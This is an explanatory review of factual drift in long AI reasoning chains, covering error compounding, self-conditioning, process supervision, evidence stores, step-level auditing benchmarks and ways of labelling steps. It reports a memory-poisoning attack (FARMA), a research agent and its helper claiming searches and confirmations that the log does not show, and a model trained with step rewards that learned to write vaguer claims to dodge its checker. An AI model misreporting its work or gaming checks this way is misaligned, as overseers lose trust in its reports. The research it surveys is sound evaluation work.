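# Process supervision and verified-evidence memory against factual drift in long AI reasoning chains

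## How long reasoning chains drift from the facts, and two defences

Many current language models answer a hard question by first writing out intermediate work, such as a search query, a note on what the search returned, a provisional conclusion and another query. This sequence is a reasoning chain, and a step is any part of it that someone could judge alone. Chains let a model reach answers that it could not produce in one go, but they also let it build later steps on a false claim. A model can pick up an unsupported claim at step 2, rely on it at step 3 and build on step 3 at step 4, and every step after the second may look sound when checked alone. Factual drift is the growing gap between a chain's claims and what the evidence supports, as the model reuses unsupported claims as premises.

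Multi-hop questions, which need several facts in sequence, each pointing to the next, show drift in its simplest form. Suppose a model with a search tool has to answer the question "Which river runs through the birthplace of the architect of building B?" In step 1, it looks up building B but names the engineer instead of the architect. In steps 2 and 3, it correctly finds the engineer's birthplace and the river that runs through it. The answer is wrong, although only the first step was false, and the last step, which a reader is most likely to check, is supported by a good source.

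*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and first-party reports, separates factuality (whether a claim is correct) from source faithfulness (whether the supplied evidence supports it). A model that guessed the architect's name correctly would pass on factuality but fail on source faithfulness. Drift concerns source faithfulness, because a chain that relies on guesses will eventually rely on a wrong one.

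### Errors reused as premises

The river chain starts from an unsupported premise, but a bad inference can set off the same process. Yu and colleagues give an arithmetic example in which a model had to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. It gave the remainder of 1024 as 29 instead of 1 and got the other three remainders wrong too. It then multiplied these remainders and reached 27 instead of 3. Because the answer agreed with the earlier steps, a check for internal consistency would have found no error. Correcting only the final answer would have left the earlier errors in place.

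A model may state something false and never use it again. Showing that it reused an error requires evidence that a later step depends on the error, not just that both steps are wrong. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often ordinary chains reuse their errors. The most direct evidence in the survey comes from a staged attack called FARMA, in which forged reasoning was put into a model's memory and the model later drew on it. This shows that reuse can happen, but it is little help in estimating how often it happens without an attack.

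Small error rates compound over a long chain. If each step is right with probability p, regardless of what came before, and a single error ruins the chain, then a chain of t steps is free of error with probability pᵗ. With a 1% error rate per step, about 37% of hundred-step chains contain no errors (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If a checker catches and repairs 80% of errors, the surviving error rate falls to 0.2% per step, and about 82% of hundred-step chains end with no errors (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82).

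*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps at which a chain's chance of success falls to a given level s. This is H = ln(s) / ln(p), rounded up, where p is the accuracy of each step. For an even chance of success, that gives 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 347 steps at 0.2%. Compounding therefore makes small improvements in step accuracy valuable, and checkers too, although people usually cite it as bad news about long tasks.

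For illustration only, Sinha and colleagues assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the model never corrects itself. Real models sometimes do correct themselves, which makes the 37% estimate too pessimistic, but their accuracy per step also tends to fall as a chain grows, which has the opposite effect. Correcting a step may also not be enough to repair the answer, since Yu and colleagues point to an audit in which models accepted valid corrections to a step but did not always recover the final answer.

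### Self-conditioning

Reuse spreads an error to later steps that logically depend on it, but errors can also lead to more errors without any logical link. Training largely teaches a language model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes may be more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and built an experiment to isolate it.

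Researchers gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet even the best performer, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier answers in the models' histories with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy on that turn was somewhat lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Errors in the history lowered it further, and it kept falling as the share of errors rose. A turn counts as right if the model adds correctly to whatever total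 came before, so these drops reflect new mistakes rather than inherited wrong totals.

Even models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got worse when the history contained errors, though they stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns when it contained none.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary prose. Models wrote long answers to open-ended factual prompts, and a Claude model with web search labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. In the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was between 1.08 and 1.71 times as likely immediately after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size. To test whether hard topics explained the clustering, Chakrabarti also restricted the comparison to answers that contained both kinds of claim,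 and the effect held.

The title suggests a stronger result than this. Over the same range, the rate of unsupported claims after a supported one fell from 0.74 to 0.29, so the ratio grew while its denominator shrank. Multiplying the ratio by that rate shows that the chance of a second unsupported claim after a first also fell, from roughly 80% to roughly 50%. Larger models snowball faster in relative terms but make fewer errors overall, so they are still the better choice for anyone who wants fewer false claims.

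Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning across several samples, and people use it to flag likely fabrications. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed other unsupported claims than on the first one in a run. A check that relies only on the model's own confidence is therefore weakest where drift has set in, which is a reason to check claims against something outside the model.

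It is doubtful how much of this carries over to reasoning chains. Chakrabarti ran the models with their thinking mode off and says reasoning chains are outside the scope of the work. Sinha and colleagues did test Qwen3 models with thinking on, which were trained by reinforcement learning to reason before each reply, and the effect disappeared. Accuracy on turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning may push a model towards getting the task right rather than merely continuing the text, or that the effect may disappear because the set-up strips old reasoning from the history, so the model reasons afresh on each turn. Telling models to recheck their previous total worked much less well. Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context, while Qwen3 thinking models made new arithmetic errors during the recheck.

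Self-conditioning is thus a smaller problem for models that think than for models that do not, at least on running totals, though messier tasks may differ. When Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks, they judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, though they admit that such judgements are subjective. Even a model immune to self-conditioning would get the river question wrong, because steps 2 and 3 contain no new mistake and carrying them out correctly on the wrong man still leads to the wrong river.

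### Facts lost along the way

A chain can also fail because a fact given at the start stops having any effect. *RecaLLM* (2026) calls one version of this "lost in thought". In its test, a model works through a maths problem and must then look up a value in a dictionary that has been in its context all along. A follow-up experiment took 200 cases per model and context length in which the maths was right. It found the point in each chain where the model first tried the lookup, and tested whether the model could produce the correct value from there. This rules out bad reasoning, a forgotten key and a mismatch between the model's wording and the dictionary's as causes of failure. Models still failed often, especially with the longest contexts.

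Very long reasoning chains can fail completely. *Free()* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, scored 0% on complex tasks that needed more than 80,000 tokens of thinking. Adding a module that periodically deleted redundant steps brought accuracy back to about 50%. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) had already found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that, for each problem, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy declined beyond a certain length of reasoning, and that very long chains sometimes ended in nonsense. The recovery after deletion suggests that clutter explains such failures better than forgetting does, since deleting text should make forgetting worse.

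*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compares six reasoning models with 33 standard ones. The reasoning models averaged 178.0 on its score for retaining the items stated first, while the standard models averaged 150.3. The reasoning models had no such advantage on its score for retrieving later updates. OpenAI's o1 ranked first of the 39 models on early items but 35th on updates. If a chain gets the engineer's name wrong at step 1 and a correction arrives at step 4, a model with this pattern may retain the wrong name better than the correction.

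*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) suggests that a model's old reasoning may matter less than expected. When small agents reasoned afresh on each turn, the rate of violations (the errors under study) stayed low whether or not their earlier reasoning remained in view. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 1.4 to 2.3%, compared with 22.8% without reasoning. Keeping all the earlier reasoning did help in one setting, by 2.8 percentage points, and the estimated benefit of keeping old reasoning was larger in longer episodes.

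So a chain can often drop its old deliberations, but it needs to keep the facts it established. Sinha and colleagues found that a model performed better when they showed it only its most recent turns, but they note that this works because a running total depends only on the latest value. In a multi-hop question, the architect's name from step 1 may matter again at step 9, so the name has to be kept until then, preferably without the deliberations around it.

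### Do reasoning models make more factual errors?

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which covers papers up to June 2025, leans towards the view that models that reason at length are less accurate about facts. It cites several studies that found more hallucination in reasoning models, both on factual questions and on questions with no answer, which the models struggled to decline.

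Yu and colleagues, writing more than a year later, ask for stronger evidence. To show that better reasoning reduces factual accuracy, they say, a comparison must change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and find that reasoning ability rose by more than a preset margin (ΔR > δR) while factual reliability fell by more than another (ΔF < −δF). None of the 58 sources they reviewed passed this test, even when they dropped the requirements on margins and statistical reporting.

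This leaves open whether training models to reason makes them less accurate on facts. One study compared 12 pairs of systems. All four whose training combined worked demonstrations with reinforcement learning improved on both of its factual question sets, while the three that used reinforcement learning alone got worse on one of them, TriviaQA. The systems differ in data, rewards and optimisation methods all at once, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the decline. Within a single fixed model, extra thinking improves the recall of facts. Chains that contain a wrong fact end in a right answer less often, but the wrong fact may not be the cause, since hard questions may produce both. The survey is an unpublished manuscript that covers a hand-picked set of studies, and a decisive study may lie outside it. On present evidence, the label "reasoning model" is a limited guide to factual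 accuracy, and how a model learned to reason deserves a closer look.

### Two defences

The usual way to train or select a model is outcome supervision, which scores the final answer. On the river question, the wrong river lowers the score of all three steps, though two of them were fine. Worse, if the engineer and the architect had come from the same town, the river would have been right and the false step would have been rewarded. Process supervision instead uses a step grader, which the literature calls a process reward model (PRM), to score each step. Those scores are used to train or steer the planner, the component that decides what to look up or work out next.

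*The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, makes an early general case for process supervision. It compares systems built from tasks that people can understand, with direct supervision of their reasoning steps, to systems optimised end to end for final results. For example, a developer could train one network to map questions straight to answers, or separately train networks to turn questions into search queries, search results into relevant extracts and long answers into short ones, each on human demonstrations or feedback. Two arguments favour the second design. Supervising steps works where outcomes arrive too late or never, as in long-range forecasting, and it removes the incentive to game a proxy for good outcomes. Ought acknowledges that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, and that it has a record of beating structured systems in vision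 and language. The idea predates the post. According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, Holden Karnofsky, who cited the post in his own writing on AI alignment, got it mainly from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Uesato et al. (2022) and Lightman et al. (2023) then tested step-level feedback in mathematics.

Step grading is easier in mathematics, because a grader can often judge a step by what precedes it. A grader that checked only whether each step follows from the last would accept the whole river chain, so someone also has to check a source to see who designed the building.

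The other defence is an evidence store, a memory outside the chain that holds only checked claims and their sources. A verifier compares each claim with the evidence, and an admission gate keeps out any that fail. Each entry includes its provenance, a record of the source and earlier claims it depends on. Truth maintenance systems in the 1970s already recorded the reasons for each belief to show which other beliefs had to go when a reason failed. In the river chain, the birthplace depends on the name from step 1, and the river depends on the birthplace. If the name turns out to be wrong, the provenance shows that the other two need rechecking, even though both are correct statements about the engineer. But if a false claim gets past the gate, later steps will rely on it as verified.

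The two defences meet in a feedback loop, a cycle in which the result of a check goes back to the planner and the planner revises its work. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, describe AI research systems as a closed loop of query planning, information acquisition, memory management and answer generation. Put a separate verifier between search and memory, and the loop looks like this:

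```
planner         -- query -------------------------->  search
search          -- claim and passages ------------->  verifier
verifier        -- supported: claim and source ---->  evidence store
verifier        -- unsupported or unknown: why ---->  planner
evidence store  -- checked claims ----------------->  planner
planner         -- next query, or the answer
```

"Unknown" needs to be a separate category because a failed search does not make a claim false. When a claim is unknown, the system may need to run another query or give no answer.

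For the river question, the planner first sends a query for the designer of building B, and the search returns a page that mentions both the engineer and the architect. The model proposes the engineer. The verifier finds that the page credits him with the structure and the architect with the design, so it returns the claim to the planner with that reason attached. The planner sends a second query, and the search for a birthplace begins only after the architect's name is stored with the page as its source. If the check had come after step 3, the planner would also have had to discard two further findings, which were true but followed from the wrong name.

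## Measuring drift and finding the step where it began

To improve a planner or a verifier, a developer has to find where chains go wrong, and the score on the final answer is little help. As the river example showed, a wrong answer does not reveal which step failed, and a chain with a false step can still reach the right river. A model could also earn full marks by recalling the river from training without opening a source.

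This also happens in real runs. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent (a system that searches the web over many steps and writes up what it finds) that had to identify an essay on a 19th-century war. One clue was that the essay's author later gave seven talks on the siege of Leningrad. The agent handed the search to a helper agent, which reported that the historian Alexis Peri matched on all seven talks. The log contains no searches by the helper, and several of the talks had no clear link to the siege. The main agent adopted the report, claimed to have confirmed the other clues too, and gave the correct title. Many of the models that later audited the log found nothing wrong, probably because the answer was right.

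Wang and colleagues collected 2,790 runs, and experts found at least one error in 97.3% of the failed runs, 36.9% of the successful ones, and 67.7% of all runs. These figures imply that about 27% of the runs with an error still ended in a right answer. The experts could see the reference answer, so they knew which runs had failed and may have searched those more closely. The real difference in error rates between failed and successful runs may therefore be smaller.

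### Labelling a chain claim by claim

The alternative is to grade the path as well as the answer. Studies differ in the details, but the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Split the chain into claims that someone could check one at a time.
2. Pair each claim with the evidence the model had gathered by that step.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, and note which earlier claims it relies on.
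4. Find the first unsupported claim that the chain goes on to use.
5. See whether the chain corrects, confirms or drops that claim before it answers.

The timing of evidence matters because a source found at step 9 may show that a claim made at step 2 was true, but not that the model had grounds for it at step 2. The definition of a claim also matters. A research agent that searches for a person's name to see whether he fits has not yet made a claim. Under the rules of Wang and colleagues, the name becomes a claim once the agent treats it as settled, and failed searches and abandoned guesses do not count as errors.

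The labels give three measures. The share of supported steps is the fraction of steps with adequate evidence. The position of the first error is the first step with an unsupported claim. The recovery rate is the share of chains with an unsupported claim in which the model repairs that claim before answering.

Two invented chains both end with the right river. In chain A, the model finds the architect's name in a source, recalls his birthplace without looking it up, finds a source for the river through that town, and checks the river in a second source. In chain B, the model first names the engineer, then rereads the page and replaces him with the architect. It then finds sources for the architect's birthplace and the river.

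| Measure | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Right | Right |
| Supported steps, each judged alone | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Supported steps, counting their premises | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| First error | Step 2 | Step 1 |
| Repaired before the answer | No | Yes |

The recovery rate for the pair is 50%. The chains look equally good when a grader judges each step alone, because the two sources on the river in chain A are sound. Their scores differ only when a step must also have support for the claims it builds on. Chain B is the one to trust even though it makes its first mistake earlier, so the position of the first error helps locate what to fix but isn't a good way to rank chains.

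### StepGap: types of error and their repairs

To fix a failed step, the planner needs both its location and the kind of repair required. *StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts unsupported steps by the repair they need.

| Type | Example from the river question | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claim | The model names the engineer, but the page names the architect as designer | Withdraw the claim |
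| Irrelevant evidence | The page describes a different building with the same name | Search again |
| Missing bridge | The page shows that the architect went to school in the town, but not that he was born there | Search for the missing link |

The first type also covers steps where the model pursues the wrong relation or gives up on a question when the evidence contains the answer.

StepGap, the checker, uses two models. A large language model checks that the step seeks the right information and that the evidence is about the right entity, then picks out a quotation. A small model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, compares the quotation with the claim. If the quotation implies the claim, the step passes. If it contradicts the claim, the step gets the first label. If it does neither, the step gets the third. When a final answer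 has no quotation to support it, the small model checks passages from earlier steps, because a multi-hop answer often depends on them. The small model receives only the two texts it compares, so the large model's judgements cannot affect its result.

Ji and colleagues tested StepGap on 181 steps from 82 multi-hop questions. The chains came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that answered only 16% of the questions correctly, and human annotators found gaps in 59% of the steps. StepGap found 73% of those gaps, and 71% of the gaps it reported were real. Its F1, a single score that falls with missed gaps and false alarms, was 72.0. A version that used a language model for every stage scored 70.1, but the sample is too small to tell the two apart. Ji and colleagues prefer StepGap because removing a stage lowered its score, but they tried this with only two of its five stages, and the drops they report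 do not match the scores printed beside them.

Some scoring methods reward a checker for flagging too much. One common method is based on whether the checker raised any alarm on each question that the model got wrong. If a share w of the questions have wrong answers, a checker that flags every step earns an F1 of 2w/(1+w). On this set w is 0.84, which gives 0.91, well above StepGap's 0.81. Ji and colleagues recommend scoring individual steps instead, but that has the same problem. Gaps occur in 59% of steps, so flagging every step would earn an F1 of about 0.74, again more than StepGap. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of gaps caught and the share of sound steps passed, is harder to inflate this way. StepGap scores 60.6% on it, where 50% is no better than chance.

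StepGap found a gap behind 12 of the 13 right answers, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that right answers often lack full support. This is weak evidence, because StepGap raises so many false alarms and found gaps behind a smaller share of the wrong answers (56 of 69). The human labels behind the 36.9% figure are better evidence for the same point.

Ji and colleagues also used the labels as a training reward, with a larger reward if the next step made the matching repair. Across three training runs, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of exactly correct answers was 35.4%, up from 32.1% with a reward for final answers only. (The abstract's gain of 5.6 points compares single runs.) A reward that distinguished only between gap and no gap gave 31.0%, so distinguishing types of gap seems to help. The reward included a small bonus for contradictions that the checker caught, because penalizing them had taught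 the model to write vaguer claims that were harder to reject. On Llama-3.1-8B, the full reward lowered accuracy from 28.1% to 25.4%. Ji and colleagues suspect that the reward sizes, which they tuned on Qwen, do not suit Llama.

### Where research agents go wrong

StepGap's chains have two or three steps. Wang and colleagues built their collection to study the much longer chains that research agents produce. They ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two agent frameworks, on 465 tasks from three benchmarks. They cut every log into spans, each a stretch of work on one local goal, such as checking a date. Two language models flagged possible errors, and two human experts from a pool of seven checked these against the log. A span counted as an error if it introduced, relied on or finalised an unsupported claim that affected the answer.

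Errors appeared in 2.9% of the spans in which the agent searched, 60.5% of those in which it chose between candidates, and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the answer. Some of this difference follows from the labelling rule, since a search doesn't commit the agent to anything. Even so, a developer who can't afford to check every span would do well to check those in which the agent commits to a choice or an answer.

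Wang and colleagues picked 1,000 runs with clear errors, averaging about 12 spans each, to test whether models could find the errors unaided. They also wrote an auditing procedure called DRIFT. It first lists the claims the answer depends on, recording where each one appears and which later spans use it. It then searches the log for support for each claim, and finally traces weak claims forward to see whether the agent relied on them.

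With DRIFT, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an F1 of 54.9 for finding error spans, up from 21.9 when it only read the log. Finding the first error was much harder. With DRIFT, the model identified it in 24.1% of runs, up from 11.3%, but in only 12% of the harder runs. A random pick from 12 spans would be right about 8% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better, and DRIFT increased token use by a factor of 1.6 to 4.7 across the four models. Newer models may do better, though Wang and colleagues found no consistent gain from size among the Qwen models they tried.

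One run shows why the first error is hard to find. An agent had to identify a snooker match from a long list of conditions, and it settled early on the 2021 UK Championship final without checking most of them. Several spans later, it used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a condition about the loser. Most auditors flagged this plain contradiction but missed the earlier choice of match that led to it. If the planner in a feedback loop goes back only to the flagged step, it keeps the wrong match.

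Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, studied six research agents, five of them commercial. They split each run much more finely, into individual claims and planned actions. Of their 100 questions, 75 were the existing benchmark questions on which two other agents hallucinated most. They made each of the other 25 unanswerable by changing a condition in a solvable question. The rates below therefore come from a stress test and don't describe everyday use.

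| Share of … | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| claims that no retrieved source supports | 9.8% (Perplexity) | 15.1% (Grok) |
| claims that cite the wrong source | 7.5% (OpenAI) | 21.4% (Salesforce) |
| the question's conditions that the agent never addressed | 4.2% (OpenAI) | 28.5% (Salesforce) |
| planned actions built on an earlier hallucination | 0.2% (Perplexity) | 1.8% (Qwen) |

Grok does not display its planning, so the last two rows leave it out.

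The last row is the closest we have to an estimate of how often ordinary chains reuse their errors, and it is surprisingly low. But it covers only planned actions, so it doesn't count false claims that an agent repeats from one summary to the next. When Zhan and colleagues also traced links between claims, they found that more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the run for the Gemini and OpenAI agents. Salesforce's open-source agent had fewer of these early errors, and over 40% of its errors came in the last third. Zhan and colleagues linked two claims when one implied the other, which doesn't establish that the first led to the second. An agent that reads the same misleading page twice can make both claims without basing the second on the first.

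The study also shows how a final score can be misleading. On the 50 questions that had either a short answer or no answer, Salesforce's agent had the highest accuracy of the six agents, at 40%. It got every answerable question wrong, and its entire score came from declining to answer 80% of the unanswerable ones.

### What models do with a false premise

Neither study gives a recovery rate. Wang and colleagues told their annotators not to count mistakes that the agent had corrected, so those mistakes are missing from the data. *PHRBENCH* (2026) tests recovery by planting a false statement in the context given to the model. Its 460 questions cover chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Each comes with one truthful piece of added context and several versions that contain a single falsehood, 3,900 in all. The researchers tested 18 models and recorded whether each response accepted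 the falsehood, worked around it or corrected it, regardless of whether the final answer was right.

Accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with the false context than with the truthful one. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most, from 61.6% to 44.7%. Misreported facts about the task lowered accuracy the most, while outdated scientific theories had almost no effect. This is worse for a multi-hop chain than the reverse would be, because a wrong name at step 1 is a misreported fact.

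Corrections were uncommon, ranging from 2% of responses for GLM-4-9B to 39% for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5.2 corrected the falsehood in less than 4% of responses. For 11 of the 18 models, fewer than one response in ten both corrected the falsehood and reached the right answer. Qwen3-235B did both in 24.9% of responses, so roughly a third of its corrections still ended in a wrong answer. A low correction rate is not always a bad sign, because a model that ignores a false premise avoids drift as well as one that refutes it. GPT-5.2 worked around the falsehood in 55% of responses. How often models accepted the falsehood matters more here, and that rate ranged from 20% to 60%.

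Larger models corrected more often. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 7.6% at 1.5 billion parameters to 26.5% at 72 billion. Larger models also lost more points of accuracy, which *PHRBENCH* calls a "strong-model trap", but they had more correct answers to lose. In the Qwen2.5 family, the loss was about 16% of the smallest model's accuracy with truthful context and 15% of the largest model's. This share grew with size in the Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 families, so the trap may be real for some models.

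The test conditions differ from those of a drifting chain. The researchers wrote the false statements, and a model may treat its own earlier mistakes differently. The models also had no search tool to check the statements, and their responses were short, averaging at most about 415 tokens for any model.

### How reliable are the measurements?

Most of these numbers depend on a model acting as judge, or on people correcting one. The usual test of a judge is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of labels, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The two annotators in the StepGap study reached 0.704 on whether a step had a gap. By type, they reached 0.71 for irrelevant evidence, 0.68 for contradicted claims and 0.43 for missing bridges, of which there were only nine. The kappa between StepGap and the human labels was 0.284. Ji and colleagues attribute the low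 score to the difficulty of the task, but their annotators agreed with each other far more on the same steps. They also report high agreement between StepGap and a "teacher" checker on 1,000 further steps. The teacher uses the same two models as StepGap, so this agreement shows that the system is consistent but doesn't show that it is right.

A stronger model is not necessarily a better judge. When Ji and colleagues used GPT-5-mini for every stage, it labelled 88% of steps as irrelevant evidence and never used either of the other two error types.

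Zhan and colleagues went further in checking their evaluator. Two people labelled about 8,800 claims, actions and other units from 20 runs, with a kappa of 0.83 before they discussed their differences. In a first comparison, 71% of the units had discrepancies, and after three rounds of changes to the evaluator about 4% did. Because they tuned the evaluator on these runs, 4% is a best case. Its claim verifier scored 95.2% on FEVER, a standard set of claims about Wikipedia, and 87.3% on a scientific set. Both sets consist of single claims, so they don't test whether the evaluator can split up a chain or trace dependencies.

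Wang and colleagues report no agreement figure, although each of their seven experts spent over 300 hours on the labels. The experts started from errors that language models had already proposed, which may have drawn their attention away from errors the models missed. *AgentHallu* (2026), another benchmark for finding the step responsible for a hallucination, asked four models to name that step and then discarded every run on which all four agreed. This presumably keeps the test hard, but developers can learn little from its scores about how well judges do on ordinary runs.

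Researchers also choose how large a step is. Wang and colleagues' test runs have about 12 spans each, while Zhan and colleagues counted about 440 claims and actions per run in their audit. A single bad claim makes a whole span count as wrong in the first study but affects only about 0.2% of the units in the second, so their error rates are not comparable. It is also not always clear where an error starts. In the snooker run, the experts placed the first error in the span where the agent brought up the 2021 final as a likely candidate. Under the study's rules, a tentative guess is not an error, so another annotator could reasonably have chosen the next error span, where the agent called the match a strong candidate. An auditor who agreed with that annotator would have scored zero for first-error accuracy.

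Finally, the benchmark may be at fault. Ji and colleagues found that it marked some right answers wrong because their wording differed slightly from the reference. One of their examples has a deeper problem. The question is how many passengers the airline operating in Whitehorse, Yukon, handled in 2012. The reference answer is 294,000, but the retrieved passage gives that number for the terminal. The checker that relied on a language model throughout flagged the step because a terminal is not an airline. StepGap accepted the step, and Ji and colleagues call this correct because only one commercial airline uses the terminal. The passage does not mention that fact, so by their own definitions the step has a missing bridge.

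Reference answers can also go out of date, and reference chains can contain false steps. For this reason, the work on SAFE, a method for checking chains as they run, includes an audit of benchmarks. If the reference for the river question named the engineer, a model that correctly found the architect would be marked wrong at step 1, and every later step that relied on the architect's name would count as drift.

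## Labelling steps and training a step grader

The studies above labelled a few thousand chains at most to measure drift. Correcting drift requires a step grader that can score every step a planner takes, and training one requires many thousands of labelled steps. The grader is usually a language model that reads the question and the chain so far, then outputs the probability that the latest step is good. Training moves these probabilities towards the labels, so the grader learns whatever the labels measure, which may not be whether the step is true.

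Labels come from four sources, listed roughly from most to least expensive: people, a stronger model acting as judge, repeated attempts to finish the chain, and comparison with known facts.

### Human labels and the mathematics experiments

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision, on grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, defined as a step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. The researchers discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or problems were ambiguous, which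 left 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

Such a label records a person's judgement of the whole chain up to that point. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also looks only for the first error, on the grounds that "correct" becomes ambiguous after that. Uesato and colleagues' rule is harsh on search chains. It would mark every step of chain B in the previous section as incorrect, including the switch from the engineer to the architect.

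The researchers then sampled 96 solutions to each problem and used each of two graders to choose among them. They had trained one grader on the human labels and the other only on whether each solution ended in the right answer.

| How the system chose | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Grader trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
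| Grader trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two graders' results are too close to distinguish, and the graders aren't independent, because the researchers had so few human labels that they initialized the step-trained grader from the outcome-trained one. Surprisingly, the outcome-trained grader's scores agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcomes it was trained on. A wrong step in arithmetic seldom leads to the right number, so checking the steps may be the easiest way to predict the result. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to their dataset. There is less reason to expect it with multi-hop questions, where a false step often still leads to a right answer, as it did in over a third of the successful research runs described earlier.

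Lightman et al. (2023) took human labelling further with PRM800K, a collection of step judgements on mathematical solutions. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), they trained a grader to classify each step as valid or invalid. Later papers credit them with showing that checking individual steps improves mathematical reasoning. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes these labels as high-quality but slow, expensive and hard to scale because they require expert annotators. *AutoPRM* (2024) collected Uesato-style labels for common-sense questions as well, again giving annotators a standard solution to compare against.

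### A stronger model as judge

Using a language model instead of human annotators makes labels much cheaper. The labels then show whether the model judges that a step satisfies a written rubric, so they depend heavily on what the rubric says. *VersaPRM* (2025), a grader for several domains, uses a rubric under which a step is acceptable only if it can be verified with common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference. A step that needs obscure references is marked "BAD", so a step that correctly states a little-known architect's birthplace would be marked "BAD" too.

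Other rubrics directly assess the use of evidence. *FaithMed* (2026), on medical reasoning, scores a search step on how it acquires evidence and later steps on how they appraise and apply it. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check whether sources support claims, gives 30% of the reward to grounding and 30% to the reasoning steps, but only 15% to the final label. A model rewarded mainly for the label could guess it and support the guess with incoherent reasoning.

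Step rewards from a judge do not always help training. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried rewards from a judge, rule matching and measures of uncertainty, and none gave a useful training signal at any of three model sizes. Where a plausible reward existed, it suited only one kind of task.

### Repeated completion: useful steps and true ones

Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method for mathematics, labels steps without anyone reading them. A model continues the chain from a given step N times, and as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) sets out, the label is the fraction of continuations that reach the reference answer:

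label = (completions that end in the right answer) / N

This estimates whether a step leads to the right answer, which is different from whether it is true. Suppose that the engineer and the architect of building B were born in the same town. The engineer has a long biography online, while the architect shares his name with a better-known painter from elsewhere. A model completes the chain 16 times from each version of step 1, with these invented results:

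| Claim in step 1 | True? | Completions that reach the right river | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer designed building B | No | 14 of 16 | 0.88 |
| The architect designed building B | Yes | 3 of 16 | 0.19 |

The model finds the shared birthplace at once from the false claim, but from the true one it usually follows the painter to the wrong town. A grader trained on these labels would learn to prefer the false claim. A better search tool might raise the true claim's label to 0.88 too, without making the claim any truer. Chance also affects the labels. With 16 completions, a step from which the model succeeds half the time can easily get any label from 0.25 to 0.75.

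Completion labels make more sense for steps that are neither true nor false. A search query can only be useful or useless, and the share of completions that succeed is a fair measure of its usefulness. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly says that an agent's individual actions are often not clearly right or wrong, so developers have to estimate their value from outcomes.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats correctness as an intrinsic property of a step and uses the grader's confidence to correct noisy automatic labels. This raised the grader's F1 score for telling correct steps from incorrect ones by up to 27 points. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) avoids completions. It measures how far a step shifts a model's probabilities towards the right answer and away from a wrong one,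 using less than a fifth of the computation. But naming the engineer could also make the right river more probable, so these labels can be misleading in the same way.

*Search-in-Context* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a check on the evidence. Each step contains a sub-question, a quotation with the number of its source passage, and a provisional conclusion. A grader trained on 16 completions per step scores the step, and the system multiplies that score by 1 if the quotation appears in the cited passage and by 0 otherwise. This catches invented quotations, but the false step would keep its score of 0.88 if it included a genuine quotation about the engineer.

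When the grader chose among 16 chains from Llama-3.1-8B, the answers had an average F1 (a measure of word overlap with the reference) of 63.5, compared with 61.4 for a majority vote. The gain over majority vote was 5.9 points on MuSiQue, a set of harder multi-hop questions, and less than one point on two of the other three sets.

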